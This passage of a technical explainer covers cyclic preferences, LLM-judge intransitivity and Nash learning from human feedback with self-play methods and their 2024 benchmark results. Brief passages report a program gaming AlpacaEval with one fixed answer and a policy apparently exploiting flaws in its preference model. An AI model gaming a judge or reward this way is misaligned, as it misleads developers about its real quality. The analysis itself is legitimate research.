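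- 1.5% with the majority of nine votes per pair.

For three equally good responses, the share is 25%, however many votes there are.

The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry with one vote per pair, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, because both probabilities equal the product of the three worths divided by the product of their three pairwise sums. If repeated votes on the same triple produce one direction much more often than the other, Bradley–Terry is wrong for that triple, even if the majority preferences form no cycle.

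### Do people choose in cycles?

Psychologists have mostly looked for cycles within one person. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported consistent and predictable cycles under specified experimental conditions, including choices between specially constructed gambles. One explanation is that people use a lexicographic semiorder, a rule that compares options on one attribute and turns to another only if they are too close on the first. Suppose gamble A offers a 30% chance of $5.00, B a 35% chance of $4.50, and C a 40% chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores differences of 5 points in the odds picks the larger prize when comparing A with B or B with C. But the same person notices the 10-point difference between A and C, and picks C for its better odds.

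Researchers still dispute whether people choose this way. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order. *Risky decision making* (2016) adds that the claimed cases of intransitivity could come from mixtures of transitive preferences, with or without response errors. A person who holds one ranking today and another tomorrow can produce a cycle over many choices, in the same way as the three annotators. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of humans and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking.

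Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, offer evidence on the other side. They designed lotteries around a paradox in which the first of three lotteries is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, let A pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pay 1, 6 or 8, and C pay 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B five times in nine, B pays more than C five times in nine, and C pays more than A five times in nine. For some of their lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choices, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered transitive explanations that allow for random error.

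The dispute over individuals matters less for preference models than for psychology, because the probability p(y ≻ y') averages over people and occasions and can cycle even if no single person's preferences do. A more serious limitation is that these researchers chose gambles likely to provoke cycles, so their results do not show how often cycles occur among answers to an ordinary prompt.

The labels that developers use contain clearer evidence of unreliability than of cycles. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found systematic inconsistency among annotators in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts. A general preference model trained on the original labels would learn the unreliable judgments as faithfully as it would learn real preferences.

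*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive but still trains a Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation. When choices form a cycle, its data pipeline corrects or down-weights the ones that contradict a trusted reward model. This removes labelling mistakes, but it would also remove real cycles, since no reward model's scores can match every choice in a cycle.

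### Cycles in model judges

Language-model judges are easier to test, because a researcher can ask them about every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models by having them compare responses to instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the results were averaged. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

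Much of the cycling in LLM judges' preferences comes from position bias. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that changed with the order of the responses. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias cannot be the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cycles more common. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to fix the problem by rewording the prompt had little effect.

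When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, the cycles among the 20 models disappeared, although the averages did not fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo even with GPT-4o and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual figure was 72%. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between all the models, with an adjustment for length, gave a ranking that had a 96.4% correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for the usual method of comparing every model with one fixed opponent. A scalar score thus summarised the models well, despite cycles on individual instructions. Preference training works on individual prompts, however, so averaging does not remove the cycles from the labels a model learns from.

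### How a general preference model goes wrong

A model that can represent any preference can also fit any error in the labels. For 100 responses to a prompt, Bradley–Terry has 99 free parameters, while a fully general model has 4,950, one for each pair. If each pair among three responses gets one vote and the votes form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot fit all three, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite. A general model can, so the logistic loss pushes its scores towards infinity. Fixing the length of the embeddings, as Zhang and colleagues do, limits the scores but does not make the votes more reliable.

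The extra freedom of a general preference model improves accuracy only when there are enough votes. Suppose three responses form a true cycle in which each beats the next 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit tends towards 50% for each pair, which is wrong by 10 points. Estimating each pair separately removes that error but adds sampling noise, so the separate estimates have a lower average squared error only beyond about 8 votes per pair. If each response beats the next 55% of the time, the threshold rises to about 33. A neural network may need fewer votes per pair because it can pool them across similar prompts, but only if the same kind of cycle recurs across those prompts.

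If a dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, a Bradley–Terry model infers the missing preference from the other two. This helps if the preferences really come from a reward for each response, but goes badly wrong if they form a cycle. A fully general model can fit the two observed pairs equally well whatever it predicts for A against C, so its prediction depends on how the network generalises. The risk of a wrong prediction grows during policy training, as the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons.

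Zhang and colleagues' results show that a preference model's better benchmark score can fail to carry over to the model trained with it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-play method, using either their embedding model or a Bradley–Terry reward model to judge its responses. With 2-billion-parameter judges, training with the embedding model gave a higher win rate against GPT-4-Turbo after three rounds (45.6% versus 42.1%), but also made responses about 17% longer. After adjustment for length, its win rate was lower (36.1% versus 40.0%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embedding model may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, but a bias towards length would produce the same pattern.

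Even a perfectly accurate preference model does not determine how a policy should respond when every response loses to some other. Nash learning from human feedback addresses this problem.

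## How does Nash learning from human feedback choose a policy?

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even when preferences form a cycle, but it may have to choose its answers at random.

Munos, Valko and colleagues named the approach and developed it for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues trace the solution itself to a 2015 paper on learning from comparisons by Dudík and co-authors, who called it a von Neumann winner.

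### The preference game

Two players each submit a policy, π and π'. Each policy answers the same prompt, and a randomly drawn annotator picks one of the two answers. The first player's payoff is the probability of being picked,

P(π ≻ π') = the average of p(y ≻ y') over y from π and y' from π',

and the second player's payoff is 1 − P(π ≻ π'). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different policy.

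John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that any such game with finitely many responses has an equilibrium. It states that the highest payoff the first player can guarantee, v, is also the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. The second player can therefore guarantee 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so their guarantees must be equal, which means v = 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every policy, including those designed to beat it.

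If there is a Condorcet winner, the only Nash policy is to give that response every time. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the samples. The Nash policy always gives A, whatever the dataset contains, as long as the developer knows the preference probabilities.

### A cycle worked through

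Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the Nash policy gives each response. If it uses all three, it must win exactly half the time against each of them. Against A, this means

0.5a + 0.1b + 0.7c = 0.5,

which simplifies to c = 2b because the probabilities add to one. The same condition against B gives c = 4a. The Nash policy therefore answers A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven.

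| Opponent | Always A | Always B | Always C | Nash policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Average over the three | 57% | 40% | 53% | 50% |
| Worst case | 30% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A has the highest average win rate, so IPO ranks it first when the comparison distribution is uniform, but the Nash policy gives it the least weight. A's average is high because it beats B by a large margin, which doesn't help against an opponent that answers C. In a three-way cycle, the Nash policy weights each response in proportion to the margin between the other two. A beats B by the largest margin, so C gets the most weight.

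### Why self-play can go round in circles

A natural way to look for the equilibrium is to train a policy against itself. At each step, every response becomes more likely in proportion to how well it does against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the step size. In the cycle above, this fails. When A is common, C gains; when C is common, B gains; and when B is common, A gains again. Starting from equal probabilities with η = 10, the policy answers C 98% of the time after 4 steps, B 93% after 11 and A 99% after 14.

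A smaller step size slows the rotation but doesn't turn it inwards. Let π\* be the Nash policy. One step changes KL(π\* ‖ π_t) by

log E[exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t))] − η·P(π\* ≻ π_t),

where the expectation is over y from π_t. The second term is exactly η/2, because π\* wins half the time against each of the three responses. The first is at least η/2, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and a policy wins half the time against itself. The distance from equilibrium therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some responses do better than others against the current policy.

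However, the average of all the policies does converge if the step size suits the length of training. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this fact to build an algorithm called self-play preference optimization (SPO). They call the Nash policy a minimax winner, a term from social choice theory. The standard way to find it is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable and requires keeping two models in memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy is enough. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they get the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so their policies stay identical.

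The theorem covers any "no-regret" learning rule, meaning one whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. With standard rules of this kind, the average policy's error falls as 1/√T over T rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error falls as 1/T.

In practice, SPO samples a response, measures the share of other recent responses it beats, and uses that share as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. SPO doesn't need a reward model, but it does need a source of comparisons, such as annotators or a preference model.

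### Experiments on simulated control

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small discrete problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They compared it with a Bradley–Terry reward model that they kept updating during training, which is a stronger baseline than the usual fixed one.

In the first test, three simulated groups each had consistent preferences over three options, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO recovered the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes. The reward-model policy usually ended up choosing a single option.

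In the second test, a four-legged robot moved on a plane divided into slices like a pizza. Each position lost to positions in the next slice, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. The ideal policy spreads its final positions evenly around the plane, away from the centre. Over training, SPO's robot traced full circles, so its average behaviour matched this policy. At any one point in training, though, the robot favoured one part of the circle, so a developer who kept only the final policy would not have had the minimax winner. The theorem is about the average policy, but the practical version of SPO returns the single policy that scores best on validation data.

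SPO also matched or beat the reward model on tasks where a true reward determined the preferences. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preferences at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out noise across many comparisons, and SPO has no equivalent step. This matters for human labels because noise in them is easier to demonstrate than cycles.

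### Adding the KL penalty

Storing and averaging every version of a large language model is impractical, so developers need the last policy to converge. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the game, which makes this possible. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

so each player pays for departing from the reference policy and gains when the opponent departs from it.

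For a fixed opponent, the best policy has the same form as IPO's optimum. At equilibrium, the opponent is the policy itself:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ).

IPO uses each response's average win rate against a fixed comparison distribution, whereas Nash learning uses the response's average win rate against the Nash policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, an economic model in which players choose better options more often but not always.

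Unlike the game without a penalty, this one has exactly one equilibrium. If π and ρ both satisfy the equation, we can take logarithms of the two versions, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y), and sum over all responses. The left-hand side becomes KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π). On the right, the preference terms are P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ), which equals 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy.

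The table shows the cycle again, with a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. IPO's comparisons come from the same distribution.

| τ | Nash policy (A, B, C) | IPO policy (A, B, C) | Best rival's win rate against Nash | Best rival's win rate against IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35%, 30%, 35% | 36%, 30%, 34% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 28%, 20%, 52% | 52%, 10%, 38% | 54% | 60% |
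| 0.01 | 15%, 27%, 58% | 97%, 0%, 3% | 50% | 69% |

With a strong penalty, the two methods barely differ because both policies stay close to the reference. The penalty also weakens the guarantee. At τ = 0.1, a rival policy that always answers C beats the Nash policy 54% of the time, and it loses the penalised game only because it is so far from the reference policy.

### The Nash-MD algorithm

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the self-play update above. Each step first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

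π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·π_ref(y)^(ητ).

It then makes responses more likely according to how often they beat this mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Penalised self-play would start from the same mixture but compare responses with π_t. Munos and colleagues prove that after each Nash-MD step,

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

Mixing in the reference policy produces the factor 1 − ητ and a term for how far π\* and the mixture each are from the reference. The update adds a term for how often π\* beats the mixture. Because both terms involve the same mixture, they combine into the payoff of π\* against it in the penalised game. That payoff is at least 1/2 because π\* is the equilibrium, so the combined terms cannot increase the distance. The remaining error comes from taking a finite step and is at most 2η².

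With a step size that shrinks as 2/(τ(t+2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps in their experiments, which gives a bound of 12.5. Bringing the bound below 0.1 would take about 1.25 million steps. The theorem also assumes exact preference probabilities and a separate parameter for each response.

The version for neural networks takes one gradient step where the theorem requires a full solution. It also mixes the two models' scores token by token, because mixing the probabilities of whole responses would require a sum over all possible responses. The weight on the reference policy becomes a separate setting. At a weight of 0 the method is self-play, and at 1 it trains the policy only to beat the reference.

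### Experiments on summarisation

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At its best, the preference model agreed with human ratings on about 78% of test pairs, and the reward model on about 76%. They then trained several smaller policies from the same supervised starting model and used the much larger PaLM 2 Large to judge which policy's summaries were better. They calculated each win rate from 2,000 of these judgments, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

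| Weight on the reference policy | Win rate against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

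The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 other models in the comparison. But the policy at 0.25 did worse than those at the next lower and higher weights, by more than the judge's sampling error, so part of the advantage at 0.125 may be luck in a single training run.

The best-response policy did poorly even against the starting model, the one opponent it had trained to beat. Munos and colleagues suggest that it exploited flaws in the preference model. But it also scored lower than self-play, 93.3% to 98.1%, on its own training objective, its win rate against the starting model as judged by the preference model and adjusted for the KL penalty. A fully trained best response would have scored at least as high as self-play, whether or not it exploited flaws, so incomplete training probably explains part of the result. Once a policy beats a weak, fixed opponent almost every time, further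 improvement barely changes its win rate. In self-play, the opponent improves too, so further improvement still affects the win rate.

Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show Nash methods are better than RLHF, because they used a different model of preferences for each and did not tune the methods thoroughly. The experiment also doesn't test the benefit of handling cyclic preferences, because one policy beat all the others and a scalar score could have picked it.

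### Faster convergence

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compares the convergence guarantees of several Nash methods. The table includes the guarantees for the penalised game, and T is the number of updates.

| Method | Distance from the penalised equilibrium | Applies to the last policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online mirror descent (self-play) | falls as 1/T | no, only to the average |
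| Nash-MD | falls as 1/T | yes |
| INPO | falls as 1/T | yes, under an added assumption |
| Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) | falls exponentially | yes |
| EGPO | falls exponentially | yes |

EGPO uses an extragradient method. It first computes the policy that a self-play step would produce, then returns to the current policy and takes the actual step using each response's win rate against the predicted policy. In a cycle, ordinary self-play overshoots because it responds to where its opponent was, and using the predicted policy corrects for the opponent's movement.

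With exact preferences, each step of EGPO multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 − ητ. With noisy estimates, it converges at the same rate, but only to within a distance that depends on the noise. However, the proof limits the step size η to roughly 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. With a million responses and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is about one part in 20 million per step, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses.

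In simulations with exact preferences, EGPO converged exponentially, as predicted, and its advantage was greatest at the weakest penalty, τ = 0.01. Nash-MD, run with a constant step size, improved quickly but stopped short of the equilibrium. The theory predicts this too, because a constant step size keeps Nash-MD's opponent different from the current policy. The gradient version of Nash-MD that Munos and colleagues used on language models converged only under a strong penalty.

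With stronger penalties, penalised self-play did about as well as EGPO in these simulations. Newer theory explains why. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the last policy of penalised self-play also converges exponentially if the step size is below a limit, which works out at slightly less than 4τ for small τ and doesn't depend on the number of responses. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference at every step, and with small steps this pull outweighs the outward spiral. At τ = 0.1, the distance halves within 18 steps, but at τ = 0.008 halving can take about 2,700.

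*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) instead allows infinitely large steps, so that each new policy is the best penalised response to the previous one. It proves exponential convergence when a quantity computed from the preference function is below 1. Some such condition is necessary, because for the cycle above this procedure converges at τ = 1 but the policy keeps cycling at τ = 0.1.

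All these results treat each response's probability as a separate parameter. Tiapkin and colleagues study policies whose parameters affect many responses at once, as in a neural network. They show that self-play by gradient descent is equivalent to online IPO, which applies IPO's loss to pairs sampled from the current model. IPO's target depends on win rates against the comparison distribution, so it becomes the equilibrium condition when that distribution is the model itself. A developer can therefore train towards the Nash policy using IPO's squared error, as long as fresh comparisons are available throughout training.

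Their convergence proof for this method requires a sufficiently strong penalty, because the opponent changes as fast as the policy does. To remove that requirement, they add a second penalty for departing from a recent version of the policy. This makes the game in each round more stable, and in the next round, the second penalty applies to departures from the new solution. This proximal-point method converges to the equilibrium of the original penalised game, even when the original penalty's strength, τ, is small. The proof still assumes that the policy has no bad local optima. They verify this for simple policies, but it may not hold for a large language model.

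### Randomising between poor answers

In the example cycle, the Nash policy gives B two times in seven, although 90% of annotators prefer A to B. The policy's guarantee against hypothetical rivals does not help a user who receives B. A developer could instead have the model always answer C. C loses to B 60% of the time, but its worst-case win rate of 40% is still higher than that of A or B. Randomising raises the worst-case win rate to 50%, but the model then sometimes gives B, which has the lowest average win rate.

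The objection has limits because, without a penalty, the Nash policy never gives a response that loses to every other. Each response it uses must win exactly half the time against the policy itself, and a response that loses to every other would win less than half. The only exception would be a policy that gave nothing but that response, but any other response would beat that policy, so it couldn't be the Nash policy. However, the method compares responses only with each other, so if all the available responses are bad, the policy mixes bad responses, just as DPO would pick the least bad one. Only labels on single responses, such as KTO's, could reveal the problem.

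Swamy and colleagues defend randomisation with the case of two options that each appeal to half the population. A tiny error in a reward model could lead a policy to choose one option almost every time, leaving half the people unsatisfied. The game without a penalty doesn't prevent this either. At an exact tie, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives the same answer, and if 51% prefer one option, the only Nash policy gives it every time. The variety in this example comes from the penalty. With it, the Nash policy's log-ratio margin between the two responses is (2p − 1)/(2τ), the same as IPO's. At p = 0.51 and τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that chooses each response half the time, the Nash policy gives the majority's choice 52.5% of the time.

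Munos and colleagues make a similar argument with three types of people whose combined preferences form a nearly symmetric cycle. If the first type makes up a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each, the Nash policy gives the three responses probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first response when ε is slightly positive and the second when it is slightly negative. A KL penalty removes this sudden switch. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives the three responses about 37%, 30% and 33% of the time. The two methods do differ when the penalty is absent or very weak, because randomising makes a policy harder to beat in a cycle but doesn't increase its expected reward.

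### What happens to the strength of preferences

Another objection is that an equilibrium reflects which responses win but not how much people care about those wins. This is true when there is a Condorcet winner and no penalty, because the policy is the same whether that response beats every other with 51% of the vote or 99%.

In a cycle, the sizes of the majorities do matter, but a response can be given less often because it wins more often. If A beat B only 60% of the time in the worked example, the Nash policy would give A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. Raising A's win rate over B to 90% reduces A's share to 14% and raises C's to 57%. When A beats B more often, B becomes less useful against C, so C, which beats A, becomes safer to give.

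Win rates can also conflict with rewards when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Without constraints, always giving the second response maximizes both average reward and win rate. But suppose the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second. A policy that gives only these two has an average reward of 0.73, while one that always gives the third has a reward of 0.69. Yet the third response wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixture. The mixture has the higher average reward because the second response's reward is so large, but that response can add at most one win per comparison, however large its reward.

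The KL penalty makes the policy depend on the size of a majority, with the same compression as in IPO. When there are only two responses, the penalised Nash policy is identical to the IPO policy, so it still occasionally gives a dangerous response that every annotator rejects, which it would never do without the penalty.

Preference votes leave out some information about how strongly annotators feel. Suppose that 51% of annotators slightly prefer response y to the alternative, and the other 49% find y offensive. The recorded preference probability is 0.51, the same as if nobody cared much either way. DPO converts this to a reward gap of 0.04. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, DPO then produces y about 60% of the time, while the unpenalised Nash policy always produces it. DPO's result is milder because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a narrow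 majority means a weak preference, which we cannot confirm from the votes.

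## How are Nash methods run on language models, and how well do they do?

The self-play update makes each response more likely according to how often it beats the current policy. A language model has too many possible responses to compute every win rate or set each probability individually, so in 2024 several research groups replaced the exact update with a few rounds of something close to ordinary preference training. Their models scored well on the benchmarks of the time, but the experiments give little evidence that the game formulation was the reason.

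### One round of training

In each round, the current model π_t writes several responses, usually five to eight, to each prompt in a fresh batch. A judge, which in these experiments is another model, compares or rates them. The developer selects some of the responses, trains the model on them briefly, and uses the new model in the next round.

Training aims at the self-play update with step size η. As in DPO's derivation, comparing two responses cancels the normalising constant. The log-ratio margin, measured from π_t instead of the original reference policy, should be

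h_t = η·[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

If η = 10, y beats the current policy 70% of the time, and y' beats it 40% of the time, the correct margin is 3. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) fit this margin in different ways.

### DNO: cross-entropy, then DPO

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the logistic function to both sides of the equation and minimises the cross-entropy between them. In the example, the target is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the model's prediction is σ(h_t/η), so the loss is lowest at a margin of 3. Using the logistic function here assumes nothing about annotators, because it transforms the target and the prediction identically.

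Rosset and colleagues ran a different version on language models because accurate win rates take a lot of computation to estimate. GPT-4-Turbo scores six candidates per prompt on a six-point scale. Five come from the model in training and one from GPT-4-Turbo. A winner must score 5 or 6, and a loser must score at least two points lower, or at least one if the winner came from the model in training. The loss sets the target for every selected pair to 1, although the exact target can't exceed σ(1), about 0.73, because win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the win rates and the margin together, which leaves the intended update unchanged and moves the target closer to 1.

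Practical DNO reduces to DPO's loss with π_t as the reference policy. This loss has no finite minimum on a pair with a single label, so practical DNO, like DPO, depends on short training to limit its margins.

### SPPO: one response at a time

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit each response separately by minimising

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η·(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))².

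In the example, the two targets are 2 and −1, which again gives a margin of 3. The 1/2 replaces a normalising constant that is hard to estimate, and the replacement is exact only if every response wins half the time. The targets average to zero over responses from the current policy, π_t, but any other policy has a negative average log-ratio over those responses. No policy can therefore meet all the targets unless the win rates are equal.

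The experiments used η = 1,000. At that value, a response that wins 60% of the time should become e^100 times as likely, which is impossible for any response the model already gives reasonably often. The loss therefore mainly pushes each response's log-probability up or down according to how far its win rate is from one half. Wu and colleagues note that this connects the loss to policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that RLHF normally uses.

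SPPO is also close to IPO. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, each divided by η. If the label is certain, the loss on the pair is

(a − ½)² + (b + ½)² = ½·(a − b − 1)² + ½·(a + b)².

The a − b term is IPO's loss, up to scale. The a + b term keeps the two log-ratios opposite, so the optimum raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. DPO and IPO constrain only a − b, so both probabilities can fall.

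### INPO: IPO with a moving reference

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, work with the penalised game. Their update starts from the geometric mixture of π_t and the original reference policy that Nash-MD also uses, but it rewards responses for beating π_t. They minimise

(h_mix − η/2)²,

where h_mix is the winner's margin over the loser, measured from the mixture. This is IPO's loss with the mixture as the reference policy and 1/η in place of τ. As in IPO, the proof shows that single choices are enough, so nobody has to estimate win rates.

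The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from π_t. In the experiments, however, a judge picks the best and worst of eight responses, and training discards pairs in which the supposed best loses to the supposed worst. The theorem does not cover data selected this way. A knockout tournament finds the best and worst responses in 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

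### Online IPO and IPO-MD

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved that when the current model keeps supplying the response pairs, the solution of online IPO is the equilibrium of the penalised game. Online IPO and self-play also have the same average gradient if training treats the sampled responses as fixed data. Each IPO update uses both responses in the pair, while the gradient version of Nash-MD adjusts the probability of only one, so IPO's updates may be less noisy.

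Fresh samples affect DPO differently. With two responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solution only if annotators are evenly split. If 80% prefer y and both penalty weights are 1, the margin is 1.39 for online DPO and 0.30 for online IPO. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF policy is a solution of online DPO.

Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which keeps IPO's loss but draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies. With no weight on the reference policy, this is online IPO. With a fixed positive weight, training converges to the policy that is the best penalised response to the mixture. This is generally not the Nash policy, but the compared responses stay closer to those of the reference policy.

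### Scores from 2024

These papers report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which use a regression to adjust for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses.

| Method | Starting model | Judge in training | Rounds | Win rate before | Win rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
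| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| DNO, ten times the prompts | Orca-2.5, 7B | GPT-4-Turbo | 6 | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, 0.4B | 3 | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM, 0.4B | 3 | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Pairwise preference model, 8B | 3 | 16.0% | 42.6% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4% at the time, so the results were impressive for small models, but we can't infer much from them about current ones. The benchmark is also easy to game. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a program scored 86.5% by giving the same specially written answer to every prompt.

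Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, INPO raised its model's win rate from 10.2% to 37.8%, slightly more than its gain on AlpacaEval. But on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, the six-round DNO model scored 6.97 out of 10, up from 6.88 before training. The three-round model's accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 63.5% to 54.2%. INPO raised its model's GSM8K accuracy from 73.4% to 80.8%, but the same procedure with DPO's loss raised it to 81.3%.

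In late 2024, Tsai and colleagues re-implemented practical DNO from its published description, using GPT-4o as the judge and the source of the extra response. Three rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. So the recipe works on other models, although the team trained each configuration only once.

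None of these scores shows that a policy is near equilibrium, because a Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every opponent, and AlpacaEval uses only one. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing their models with each other, using PairRM, the training judge, to pick the winners. After the final round, a model trained with IPO's loss beat the SPPO model, so SPPO had not found an unbeatable policy as measured by the game's own payoff.

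Even with exact updates, three rounds can leave a policy far from the Nash policy. In the cycle from the previous section, the Nash policy answers C 57% of the time and B 29%. Three exact self-play steps with η = 10 produce a policy that answers C 94% of the time and B less than 1%. The convergence guarantees for DNO and SPPO apply to the average of the policies from all rounds, but both methods return a single model.

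### Changing only the loss

A Nash method could outscore offline DPO because of its game objective, its fresh samples or its judge. The fairest test of the objective keeps the online procedure and changes the loss. Wu and colleagues did this with DPO and IPO. Zhang and colleagues did it with DPO, and also ran INPO without the term that keeps it close to the original reference policy, which makes it essentially iterative IPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds.

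| Experiment and judge | DPO loss | Iterative IPO | SPPO | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, PairRM | 22.3% | 20.1% | 28.5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry reward model | 28.3% | 35.4% | – | 37.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, pairwise preference model | 28.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 42.6% |

The Nash methods come out ahead in every row of the table, but the results for iterative IPO conflict. It did worse than DPO in one set of experiments and 7 to 13 points better in the other. Iterative IPO and SPPO aim at the same self-play update, yet one led by 8 points with PairRM and the other led by 9 with the pairwise preference model. Those gaps must come from something other than the shared objective, and the two papers used different starting models, judges and tuning.

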